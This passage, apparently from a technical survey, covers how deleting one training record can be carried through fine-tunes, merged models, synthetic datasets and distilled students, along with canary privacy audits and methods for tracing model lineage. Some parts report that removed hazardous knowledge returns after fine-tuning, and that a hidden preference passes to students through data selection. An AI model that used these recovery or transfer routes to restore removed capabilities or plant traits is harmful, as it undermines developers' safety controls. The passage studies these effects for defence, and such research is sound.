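The result does not apply to three kinds of method. Some prepare for deletion during training, as SISA does with its shards and checkpoints. Replaying a recorded run also preserves the order of training. Others use the retained data as well as the forget set. Certified methods also need more than the forget set's gradients, such as stronger assumptions about the model. Yu and colleagues conclude that, for a model trained in stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set's gradients,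 working without the training history, and meeting the retraining standard.

### Adding the base model's correction to a fine-tune

A cheaper shortcut is to correct the base once and copy the correction to its fine-tunes. Write F as B + f and the correction as u = B′ − B. The company adds u to F and gets

B + f + u,

with no further training. This makes sense only if the company made B′ by editing B. A base retrained from new random weights would probably lie so far from B that the sum would be useless.

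The sum can also overshoot. In the earlier example of a fine-tune pulled toward its base, correcting the base from 6 to 4 should move the fine-tune from 7 to 5.5, because only three quarters of the change carries over to the fine-tune. Adding the whole correction moves it to 5 instead.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested the shortcut on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their unlearning method, K-FADE, changes the weights by a multiple of

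G⁻¹g,

where g is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on the forget set, and the matrix G describes how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's output on retained text. Suppose g is the same for two weights, but the first affects retained text nine times as strongly by this measure. The method then moves the second weight nine times as far. It isn't a local method, since computing G requires retained text, but it has no guarantee of matching a retrained model either.

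McKinney and colleagues used K-FADE to try to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, as measured by a multiple-choice test. It lowered the model's score from 64.3% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps, with eight texts per step, on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers or part of the forget set. Nearly all of the lost performance came back. K-FADE resisted this recovery better than two other methods, RMU and ELM, when the fine-tuning text was Wikipedia, but not when it was biology.

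Adding the unlearning update to the fine-tuned models lowered their scores again, even for models that had just trained on the forget set. K-FADE's update transferred much better than the other methods' updates. McKinney and colleagues recommend this approach to developers who keep control of the weights, such as a company that fine-tunes models for customers, because these developers can add the update again after each round of fine-tuning.

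The test checked whether a behavior had been removed, by measuring whether the fine-tunes still answered dangerous questions. It didn't compare them with fine-tunes of a base model that had never been trained on the data. That comparison would be needed to show that a request to delete the letter had been met.

If the company edited T, the outside developer could attach the existing adapter A to the new version without retraining A. This is the same kind of addition, but McKinney and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of all the weights, so it would need its own test.

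*Unmerge* (2026) also uses weight arithmetic, but within a single fine-tune. It learns to split the total change from fine-tuning into a part due to the forget set and a remainder, then removes the first part. The company could try this on F's fine-tuning data, but it wouldn't remove the influence of the letter, which came to F through B.

### Unlearning before merging

The company also has to correct M, the average of F and G. If it adds the same correction u to both parents and averages them again, M changes by u, but if it corrects only F before averaging, M changes by u/2.

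*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that merging preserves knowledge the parents share but interferes with knowledge found in only one of them. It describes earlier work that used this effect to remove unwanted knowledge. Merging F and G wouldn't remove the letter this way, since both got it from B. A correction made in only one parent is also unshared, so merging could weaken the deletion.

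Deletions made in separate models can persist after the models are merged. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) describes merging three copies of an image model, each of which had forgotten a different class (ships, airplanes or cats). The merged model had forgotten all three, but it was also worse at recognizing most other classes. Plain averaging of three models shrinks the weight change behind each deletion to a third of its size. That may be enough to stop a classifier from choosing a label without removing everything the model learned about the class.

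More careful merging may reduce this dilution and the damage to other abilities. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps only the largest weight changes from each corrected copy before averaging them. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, combines the adapters from successive deletion requests and reports that earlier deletions remain effective. These experiments all combine corrections to one original model, so none tests the company's problem of correcting two fine-tunes with different skills and then merging them.

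Merging can support exact deletion if the developer plans for it. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* proposes merged models that allow this, and groups similar tasks together to limit the loss in quality. When each part has its own data, a company asked to delete all of F's fine-tuning data can leave F out and use B + g. But B would still contain the letter, so this has the same limit as SISA with a pretrained base.

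### Does a deletion survive ordinary fine-tuning?

If the company makes new fine-tunes from B′, whether the deletion lasts depends largely on how it made B′. Unlearning often leaves knowledge that later training can restore, even when nobody intends it to. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on school mathematics or news classification weakened unlearning by NPO and RMU. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tested a method that removes everything outside a chosen subject. After the unlearned model was fine-tuned on 400 general instructions, attacks meant to get forbidden answers succeeded about 40% of the time.

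Fine-tuning can restore forgotten information even when the new data are about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model that had stopped naming certain invented authors named them again after fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other authors. A company that fine-tuned B′ on ordinary questions about people could therefore restore the letter writer's name by accident.

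A base model retrained without the data should be much safer, since it has nothing to recover. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites image-model experiments in which fine-tuning on retained data restored the forgotten material in most unlearned models, while a retrained model stayed robust. The paper also runs its own tests on models that store networks of facts, fine-tuning an unlearned model and a retrained one in the same way before comparing them. This is a fair test for a base model because some "recovered" facts may be ones that any model would learn from the new data.

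*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that whether a deletion lasts depends more on which weights change than on how far they move. Deletions last better when the changes fall on weights important for the forgotten material and avoid those needed for everything else.

Li and colleagues point out that low recovery can also be misleading, because a model that has become bad at learning anything will relearn little. Some defenses accidentally encourage this by simulating fine-tuning and then training the model to keep its old outputs on retained data, which penalizes useful learning along with any damage.

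Li and colleagues' method trains a temporary adapter to relearn the forgotten answers, then applies it to both the model being defended and a frozen reference copy. The method then trains the defended model to keep the answers suppressed while otherwise matching the reference with the adapter applied. Both models now have anything useful that the adapter learned, so the defense doesn't penalize it. On average, this cut accidental relearning by 9.9 percentage points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. When the adapter wasn't applied to the reference, relearning was similarly low, but the models learned new tasks worse than with no defense.

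A 9.9-point reduction isn't a guarantee, so if the company only edited B, it should test each new fine-tune for the letter as well as testing B′.

### When new training data bring the behavior back

In Ding and colleagues' study of MUTE, deleted behavior came back even after full retraining, because it had influenced the examples that the robots collected later. They measure this with the influence regeneration rate,

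IRR = (1/K) × Σ (success after deletion in round t / success before deletion),

where the sum runs over K rounds of further training and "success" means performing the deleted behavior. If the robots succeeded 40% of the time before deletion, and 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in the next three rounds, the rate is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5.

In the main tests, five simulated devices shared ten tasks. The deletion request came after five rounds of training, and the researchers followed the system for eight more rounds. The table gives the rates for the larger of the two models, with 3 billion parameters.

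| What was deleted | Retraining | MUTE | Model never exposed to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | 0.645 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| One device's data | 0.619 | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| One whole task | 0.810 | 0.068 | 0.105 |

The values in the last column aren't zero, because a robot can learn some of the same behavior from other data. MUTE came close to those values in all three cases. When retraining used only 20% of the affected later examples, the deleted task still came back almost completely, with a rate of 0.989.

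MUTE's influence scores were almost useless for telling which later examples the deleted data had affected, with an AUC of 0.51. The method still worked because its threshold excluded nearly every example collected after the deleted data entered training. Losing so much data lowered the robots' success rate on the remaining tasks by up to 16 percentage points compared with retraining.

A company that trains on conversations with its own models could do much the same by date, setting aside every conversation recorded since the letter entered training. It would lose a lot of harmless data, but it wouldn't have to work out which conversations the letter had influenced.

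## Experiments on leakage through synthetic data

After the company deletes the letter d and corrects B, it still has S, the dataset that B generated before the correction. The company can easily search S for the letter's sentences, but the letter could have affected S in other ways.

| Route | What it would look like in S | Would a text search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | A sentence or phone number from the letter | Yes |
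| Paraphrase | The letter's news in other words | Only if a name or other rare detail survives |
| Statistical traces | Some word combinations become slightly more common | No |
| Selection | A filter or judge model that learned from the letter keeps different texts | No |

### Copies, paraphrases and coincidences

Even an exact match may be a coincidence. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They randomly split several datasets in half, made synthetic data from one half, and searched the synthetic data for rare details from both halves. Matches with the unused half can't have come from the records used to make the synthetic data. For example, the model may have invented a plausible phone number that happens to be real.

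In one test, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on half of a set of financial documents. Its output contained 492 matches with personal details from the training half and 271 with details from the unused half. Since the halves were about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 were probably coincidences too, which leaves about 221 real leaks. So if the company finds the letter writer's phone number in S, it can't be sure the number came from the letter.

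A search can also miss real leaks. Amin and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite records without repeating exact sentences or including personal information. They then used embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, to guess which records it had rewritten. For the most unusual 5% of reader comments on *New York Times* articles, these guesses had an AUC of 0.93. A test based on word sequences, which used planted canaries, reached only 0.51. One rewritten comment about drug cartels and Colombian football used mostly new wording but kept the same argument and club names.

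There is much less evidence about rephrased pretraining data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that some canaries remain detectable after full paraphrasing, with an AUC above 0.86. However, it takes its detectability estimates from earlier studies, so the AUC figure may not be a direct measurement. Nobody appears to have followed individual records through a rephrased corpus of trillions of tokens.

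### Canaries that leave traces in generated text

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested how much someone can learn about a generator's training data from its output alone. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on film reviews or news articles, planting about half of 1,000 canaries in the data 12 times each. The model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. From this text, they estimated how likely each word is to follow another:

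P(next word | word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the word + V),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose V is 9,000, a word occurs 1,000 times, and planting a canary raises the count of one pair from 19 to 29. The estimate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. A canary's score multiplies these probabilities over all its words and compares the result with the same calculation on text from four other models, two of which had trained on the canary.

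This attack had an AUC of 0.74 for canaries taken from real reviews and 0.68 for those taken from real articles. An attack with access to the generator's probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.99, respectively. Artificial canaries had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the generator's output as from the model itself.

Searching the generator's output for the canary's text would have found almost nothing. On average, 4.9 of a 50-word canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the output when the generator had trained on the canary 16 times, compared with 4.1 when it had not trained on it. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case.

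Auditors usually plant strange text, called canaries, in training data because a model can't predict it from other data and has to memorize it. But a model asked for a film review rarely reaches a point where it would use that text. Meeus and colleagues found that stranger canaries were easier to detect with access to the model, but that detection from its output alone fell to chance for the strangest ones.

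They therefore tried canaries with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending. On film reviews, a 30-word ordinary beginning raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.76. On news, the best length for the ordinary beginning raised it only from 0.69 to 0.72, and a ten-word beginning lowered it to 0.65. A private letter is somewhat like these canaries, since it has a conventional greeting and unusual contents.

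A stronger attack trains a second language model on the synthetic text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries planted ten times each. Most of the canaries were emails that a model wrote at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on 100,000 emails written by the fine-tuned model, and checked whether this second model gave the planted canaries higher probabilities than similar unplanted ones.

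The table shows the share of planted canaries they detected when they allowed 1% of unplanted ones to be wrongly flagged.

| Canary | Copies | Word-pair counts | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature email (temperature 2) | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Real Enron email | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| High-temperature email (temperature 2) | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The second model could also complete some of the planted canaries, at least approximately, from their first 50 tokens. Like T, it had trained only on a generator's output. But the letter occurs only once in C, and even canaries with three copies were barely detectable. The second model started from the same base as the generator, which may have helped it pick up faint traces, as in subliminal learning. T started from random weights, so it probably retains less of the letter.

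Most tests on images query the generator instead of examining a fixed set of its outputs. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of image generators, links the extraction of training images to how often they were duplicated. It also warns that canary tests based on a single training run can underestimate leakage.

### Influence through selection

A record can influence a dataset even if no model generates anything from it. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether private images leak when developers use them only to choose public images for training. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image and keeps those with the highest scores. With 1,000 private images, an attacker who saw only the scores could identify 98.4% of the private images used, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

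The final model can also reveal which private images were used to select its training data. Wahdany and colleagues planted public images with unrelated captions, such as "ratatouille". They chose each one so that the selection method would probably keep it only if a particular private image was in use. A model trained on the planted image then links ordinary pictures to ratatouille, which reveals that the private image was used. With 100 private satellite images, this identified up to 21.4% of those used, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. They showed separately that five planted images leave a detectable trace among a million others, then counted how often the planted images were selected instead of training a model for every test. Removing the most exposed private images didn't solve the problem, because others became exposed instead.

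Selecting training data can also pass on a behavior. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, trained models to prefer owls, then had them choose which of eight nearly identical versions of a photograph best fitted a fixed human caption. The models did this for 8,000 photographs, and their instructions didn't mention owls. Students from the same base then trained on the chosen photographs. One student, Qwen3-VL, named owls in 39.1% of its answers, compared with 28.6% after selection by neutral models. The other three named owls at most 1.3 percentage points more often, although the probability they gave to owls also rose. Captions written by two of the four students passed the preference on to a second generation.

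If the company wants to remove a behavior from T, it also has to consider any model that filtered or ranked T's training data.

### Differentially private synthetic text

If the company trained B with differential privacy, the bound on the letter's influence also covers S and T. Audits of generators trained this way have mostly found little leakage, but some of these audits are hard to interpret.

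Amin and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma model again with ε = 10. The number of matching personal details in the financial data fell from 763 to 26, of which 15 came from the training half and 11 from the unused half. None of their own tests found a significant leak. On another dataset, the output contained no matches, but the canary test still had a significant AUC of 0.56. Finding no matches therefore doesn't prove that the output has no traces of the training data. The formal bound is also very weak, since ε = 10 allows a record to change a probability by a factor of about 22,000.

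In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) inserted unusual real records once each, which is closer to the letter's situation. When they fine-tuned a generator without differential privacy, their best attack had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of four datasets. With ε between 0.5 and 4, the best AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65, and they conclude that some leakage remains at every privacy level.

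Those lower figures are weak evidence. Each is the best of 32 tests, chosen after seeing the results, and is based on only about 50 cases with the record and 50 without it. The best of 32 useless tests could reach about 0.6 by luck. The scores also didn't consistently fall as the privacy became stricter, which is consistent with their being mostly noise.

Another approach, Private Evolution, never trains a model on private text. A server proposes candidate texts, counts each user's records as votes for the most similar ones, and adds noise to the totals before deciding which texts to keep and imitate. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited a version with a theoretical ε of 1.695 per round. Its attacks showed an ε of at least 0.68 with natural text and at least 1.11 with random strings. These figures come from the noisy vote totals, which reveal at least as much as any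 text made from them.

Private training can take much more compute. Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model with a little noise until its error on unseen emails was about the same as that of a model trained without privacy. They estimate that this took 192 chip-hours per run, compared with 16 for ordinary fine-tuning. The formal privacy guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. The noise reduced memorization, but some canaries planted only once remained detectable. The researchers didn't test synthetic text from these private models.

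### When a person appears in many records

Most of these guarantees protect one record at a time, so they are weaker for someone who wrote many letters, just as they are for a letter that appears many times. Aketi and colleagues instead protect everything one user contributes, which in their tests was up to 64 reviews or tweets. To match their ε of 1.695 for a whole user, a guarantee for single records would need an ε of about 0.026 per record.

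Protecting a user's contributions still doesn't protect everything about that person. If thirty friends mention the user's illness in their own letters, the generator can learn about it from them even if the user's letters are removed. Differential privacy also doesn't distinguish between a private rumor in a thousand records and an earthquake reported in a thousand records, so it allows a model to learn both.

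In Mitchell and colleagues' tests without privacy protections, their attack detected between 1.8% and 2.8% of planted canaries, depending on the type, when each canary appeared three times. For the same types, it detected between 17% and 33% when each appeared ten times. An audit that plants each canary once could therefore miss a serious leak about someone whose data appears often.

### What the company can do with S

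If the company changes S, it also has to retrain T, and the outside developer then has to refit A.

| Option | Cost | What it guarantees for T and A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep S, T and A | None | Nothing, unless B's original training was differentially private |
| Filter S, then retrain T and refit A | A search and two training runs | No training on the matches found, but other traces may remain |
| Regenerate S from B′, then retrain T and refit A | Generation and two training runs | The same guarantee as B′, if nothing else used the letter |
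| Discard S, T and A | Loss of the dataset and both models | Nothing from the letter remains in them, apart from copies elsewhere |

Keeping S may do little harm, since the letter occurs only once. But it gives the author no assurance, and every new student trained on S becomes another descendant of the letter.

Filtering takes much less compute than regeneration. The company could use embeddings to find paraphrases as well as exact matches, but this would also remove some coincidental matches, and it would miss statistical traces and effects of selection. Because filtering uses the letter to decide what to remove, anyone who compared the old and new versions of S might learn from the missing texts what the letter was about.

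Regeneration gives the strongest guarantee of any method that leaves the company with a usable dataset. If the company retrained B′ without the letter and repeats the original procedure, the new S and T have the same distribution as if the letter had never been in C. This holds only if T starts from random weights and the company replaces any filter or judge that descends from the old B. If B′ instead comes from an approximate method with a proven bound, that bound carries over to S and T by post-processing.

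Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, generating 100,000 emails took about 800 chip-hours, while fine-tuning the generator and training the second model took 128 each.

The company could have avoided most of this work if it had rewritten C's documents one at a time, using a model not trained on the letter. Only the letter's rewrite would then have come from d. If the company had also recorded which document each rewrite came from, it could have deleted the letter's rewrite and retrained T, as long as no filter had compared that rewrite with the others.

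Discarding S and training a new T on unrelated data would also be causally exact, but not distributionally exact. For a single letter, a reasonable compromise is to filter S now and regenerate it from B′ before training the next student.

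## Establishing which models and datasets descend from which

The company knows where F, G, M, S and T came from because it made them. It may not know about the adapter A or anything else that outsiders have built on its published models. HERD could follow influence because a server recorded every exchange, and Liu and colleagues' model inheritance graph starts from known links. For publicly shared models, someone has to find the links first, either in what developers wrote down or in traces left in the models.

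### What model hubs record

The main public record of which models descend from which is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Uploaders can name a model's base on a documentation page called a model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these cards and the site's metadata to study family trees among 1.86 million models. The families vary widely in size and shape. In the traits measured, two fine-tunes of the same base tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the base. Filling gaps in the records by linking the most similar models would therefore often join two siblings instead of a parent and its child.

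*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) describes most public models as undocumented and proposes a single graph of all models, in which researchers would infer missing links from the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that only 515,480 Hugging Face models, or 49.2%, had even a label for the task they perform.

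The entries that do exist may be wrong. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a base model is optional and that nothing verifies the name given. Mistakes can be innocent, for instance when someone re-uploads another developer's model without its history.

The link from B to T runs through the dataset S, so even a complete record of base models would miss it. Only dataset documentation could show the link.

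### Reconstructing the ancestry of datasets

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduced a platform that compares more than 120 fine-tuning datasets and includes an interactive map of how they derive from one another. Li, Shang and colleagues at the same laboratory then automated the tracing in *Tracing the Roots* (2026). They started from 83 popular datasets and followed their sources backward, producing a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links.

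For each dataset, language models read the documentation page and any papers, code repositories and blog posts it leads to. They list each source, how the dataset used it, the passage that supports the link and a confidence rating. Another model matches informal names to Hugging Face entries. The process then repeats for every source, stopping at datasets that have no known sources or predate 2020. Mathematics datasets have the longest ancestries, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose datasets. The deepest dataset, OmniThought, has a depth of 9.

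Li and colleagues' program has two main checks. It removes a link if the supposed source is newer than the dataset, and it sends low-confidence links to a human reviewer. The researchers don't report an error rate, and a reviewer wouldn't see mistakes the program made with high confidence. The first check needs correct dates, but the published results date FineWeb, a web corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, to September 2021. An error like that could make the program discard a dataset's real sources. If the documentation is vague about how a dataset used a source, the program may record direct copying by default, so someone relying on the graph might search a rewritten dataset only for exact copies. Sources that a developer never disclosed don't appear in the graph.

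The graph can still reveal routes that a developer would overlook. The dataset open-instruct-v1 includes the older dataset self_instruct and also Alpaca, which was built from self_instruct. Li and colleagues report an exact duplication rate of 46.48% for open-instruct-v1. A developer who removed a record from only one of the two sources could leave a copy from the other in place.

### Four kinds of test

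If the records are missing or doubtful, a tester can look for signs of descent in the models themselves.

| What the tester compares | Access needed | Descendants it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both models' weights | Fine-tunes, merges and pruned copies |
| Likelihoods | The probabilities each model gives to chosen text | Fine-tunes |
| Responses | Text from the student and from each possible teacher | Students trained on a teacher's answers |
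| Watermarks | Text from the student, and a secret key | Students trained on marked text |

### Comparing weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test whether two models inherited weights from a common ancestor. Their test relies on the way modern language models are built, from blocks that each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. In a simple block, one matrix, W_in, feeds a nonlinear step and a second, W_out, turns the result into the correction. Leaving out the nonlinear step, the two combine into

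M = W_out W_in.

Training gives M a strong component along the identity matrix I, even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury therefore remove that component and keep the remainder,

E = M − (tr M/d) I,

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. They match up the two models' blocks, calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of remainders, and average the results. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

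Suppose M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1) in one model, and (−1, 2) and (0, −3) in an unrelated one. Their cosine similarity is 0.64, which seems to suggest that the models are related. Both diagonals average −2. Subtracting this average from each diagonal entry leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1) in the first and (1, 2) and (0, −1) in the second, and the cosine similarity of these remainders is exactly 0.

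| Models compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and its chat version | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna, a fine-tune | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which had extensive further training | 0.336 |
| Llama 2 and seven independently trained models | At most 0.0004 |
| Small GPT-2 models and copies with up to 70% of weights removed | At least 0.855 |
| Small GPT-2 models and students distilled from them | About 0.002 |

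To control false matches, they also score the original model against independently trained ones, and call a suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them. With n independent models, the chance of a false match is at most 1/(n + 1), provided the suspect is comparable to them. With seven models, that limit is only 1 in 8, although the gap in the table is far wider than this implies. All the models compared must have the same architecture. In a test on small networks that weren't language models, copies with 85% of their weights removed still scored at least 0.58, while unrelated networks scored at most 0.20.

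Someone can disguise a copied model by shuffling the internal units of each block, which doesn't change what the model computes. Shuffling reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so it cancels out in M and leaves the score unchanged. The same shuffling removed more than 93% of the signal from an ordinary comparison of weights. A more destructive attack defeated the test on small networks, but pushing the score reliably below the threshold lowered performance by about 12%.

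With this test, the company could identify F and G as relatives of B, and probably M. It would miss T, because distilled students score near zero. Mixing in another model's weights lowers the score, and the test can't compare models with different numbers or widths of layers. It also doesn't show which model came first. If the company edited B to make B′, a fine-tune of B′ would match B too, so the company couldn't tell from a match whether an outside developer had switched to the corrected base.

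Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test a claimed parent and child more directly. They build a third model with the weights

initial weights + parent's weights − child's weights,

where the initial weights are those from which the parent's training began. They then check on sample inputs whether the parent's knowledge equals the child's plus the third model's. This also guards against false claims, such as presenting a model's grandparent as its parent. For deletion, the worrying false claim would be a developer naming a clean model as the parent in order to avoid correcting a fine-tune. But Shang and colleagues' theorem makes passing the test a necessary condition for descent, so failing it counts against a claim more clearly than passing it counts in favor.

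### Rebuilding a family tree from likelihoods

Many companies offer a model online without releasing its weights. Ogawa and colleagues' method, TRACE-Edge, needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to text the tester supplies. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to the training examples, and much of that increase remains in models later fine-tuned from that one.

Suppose P is a base model fine-tuned on mathematics, and Q is P fine-tuned further on translation. The table gives each model's average log probability per token on examples of both tasks.

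| Model | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| P | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Q | −1.3 | −1.4 |

A true parent should differ from its child mainly on one task, the child's own. For each possible parent and child, the method calculates the change on every task and scores the pair as

largest change − max(second-largest change, |smallest change|).

The changes from P to Q are −0.1 and 0.6, so the score is 0.5. The changes from the base to Q are 0.7 and 0.6, so the score is 0.1. Treating Q as the parent of P gives a score of −0.5. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score, which here is base → P → Q.

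Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with other examples of the same tasks, compared with 51% for a method that used only the similarity of the models' predictions. Calling every model a direct child of the base would have been right 32% of the time. On the trees built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TRACE-Edge scored 23% with the other examples, worse than that simple guess. The lower accuracy with other examples suggests that a tester who had only a rewritten version of the training data would also do poorly.

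The method has no control for false positives, because it gives every model except the base a parent, even if the model is unrelated. The tester also has to know all the fine-tuning tasks and have every model in the family. The tree can't represent merged models like M, since each node has only one parent. When the weights are available, a simple distance between them is a better option. It recovered every link in the same trees, though not the direction of the links.

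### Recognizing a teacher by its sentence patterns

Neither method finds students like T. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, which looks for a teacher's writing habits in its student. SCOUT gives the same prompts to the student and to several possible teachers. It replaces each word in their answers with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five of these labels, and ignores the patterns that differ least between teachers. For example, one Llama model often puts its answers under numbered step headings, while a Qwen model keeps writing "let me".

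Some teachers write in such an ordinary way that everyone's text is close to theirs, so SCOUT adjusts for this. Suppose the student's distance is 0.30 from teacher X and 0.35 from teacher Y. The other teachers are on average 0.32 from X and 0.45 from Y, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The adjusted scores are

X: (0.30 − 0.32)/0.05 = −0.4
Y: (0.35 − 0.45)/0.05 = −2.0.

The student is unusually close to Y, so SCOUT selects Y if Y's lead over the next candidate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it selects no candidate.

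Jang and colleagues tested this on 12 public models that other groups had built from students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all 12, using each of four sets of prompts. In a separate test of false matches, they trained 19 students on mathematics and 19 on conversation. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When they removed the real teacher from the candidates, SCOUT named no teacher for any student, though zero errors in 19 independent cases would still be compatible with a true error rate of almost 15%. They also kept only students that improved after distillation, which may have made the teachers easier to recognize.

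Training on a second teacher's answers can hide a model's first teacher. Jang and colleagues trained students on one teacher's answers and then on another's. A quarter of the way through the second round, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36 cases. In a similar experiment with 18 students, the researchers removed the second teacher from the candidates after the full second round. SCOUT then ranked the first teacher top in only six cases, no better than chance. When a model learned from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same time, its text became more similar to both teachers' text, but SCOUT can identify only one teacher.

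Close relatives of the teacher can also be mistaken for it. SCOUT chose DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all seven of DeepSeek-R1's students when the other candidates were less closely related, but for only one of the seven after Jang and colleagues added six other models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. If the company listed B, F, G and M as possible teachers of an unknown student, it might pick the wrong model from the right family.

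SCOUT was not tested on a teacher's answers that another model had paraphrased. Because it uses sentence structure, paraphrasing would probably remove much of the signal while keeping the facts. The students tested were also existing models fine-tuned on a teacher's answers, so the results may not carry over to T, which learned everything from S.

### Watermarks that pass to students

A watermark makes a teacher model's text easier to recognize. In one common design, the teacher uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half at each step, then slightly favors words from one half, called green. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

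A student trained on this text can learn the same slight preference. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this effect by Sander and colleagues, called *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. To check a student, the tester collects its text and counts green words. In 10,000 words without a watermark, about 5,000 should be green, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50.

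If 5,200 are green, that is four standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The tester can therefore calculate the false-positive rate without collecting unrelated models. But the calculation treats each word as an independent trial, so the tester has to count each repeated phrase only once.

Mixing in other text weakens the trace. If the excess falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2, the tester needs 100 times as much text for the same confidence. The tester can check each teacher's key separately, so two teachers with different keys don't hide each other as they do with SCOUT, though each trace may be faint. Paraphrasing replaces the word choices that carry the watermark, so it should weaken the trace too. Jang and colleagues leave it to future work to test how well watermarks survive rewriting and later training.

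The company would have had to add the watermark before B generated S. It could give B′ a new key for the next dataset, then check whether a student had learned from the old base or the corrected one.

Developers can also hide a watermark in a model's weights. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of image classifiers that found no such scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning.

### What a link proves

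A link between two models or datasets shows that one could have influenced the other, but not that a particular record passed between them. For example, in their work on contaminated training data, Li and colleagues traced which datasets descend from Omni-MATH, a test set of 4,406 mathematics problems, then searched those datasets for exact copies of the problems.

| Dataset descended from Omni-MATH | Share of its problems found |
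|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | 96.80% |
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | 79.48% |
| Caco-1.3M | 37.95% |
| Light-R1-SFTData | 2.77% |

Caco inherited 1,672 Omni-MATH problems from DeepScaleR and another dataset, although it doesn't include Omni-MATH directly. Light-R1 is also linked to Omni-MATH but contains only 122 of its problems. If the training example being traced were a randomly chosen Omni-MATH problem, the graph would flag all four datasets, but Light-R1 would have less than a 3% chance of containing an exact copy. A search for exact copies would miss rewritten versions, so these figures don't establish which problems had an influence.

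Links between models are even weaker evidence about a single record. A fine-tune's weights would still match B's even if it came from a checkpoint that the company saved before training reached the letter. A watermark in a student shows that it learned from B's text, but not that the letter affected that text. To look for the letter itself, the tester would need something like membership inference on the student, which rarely gives a confident answer for a single record.

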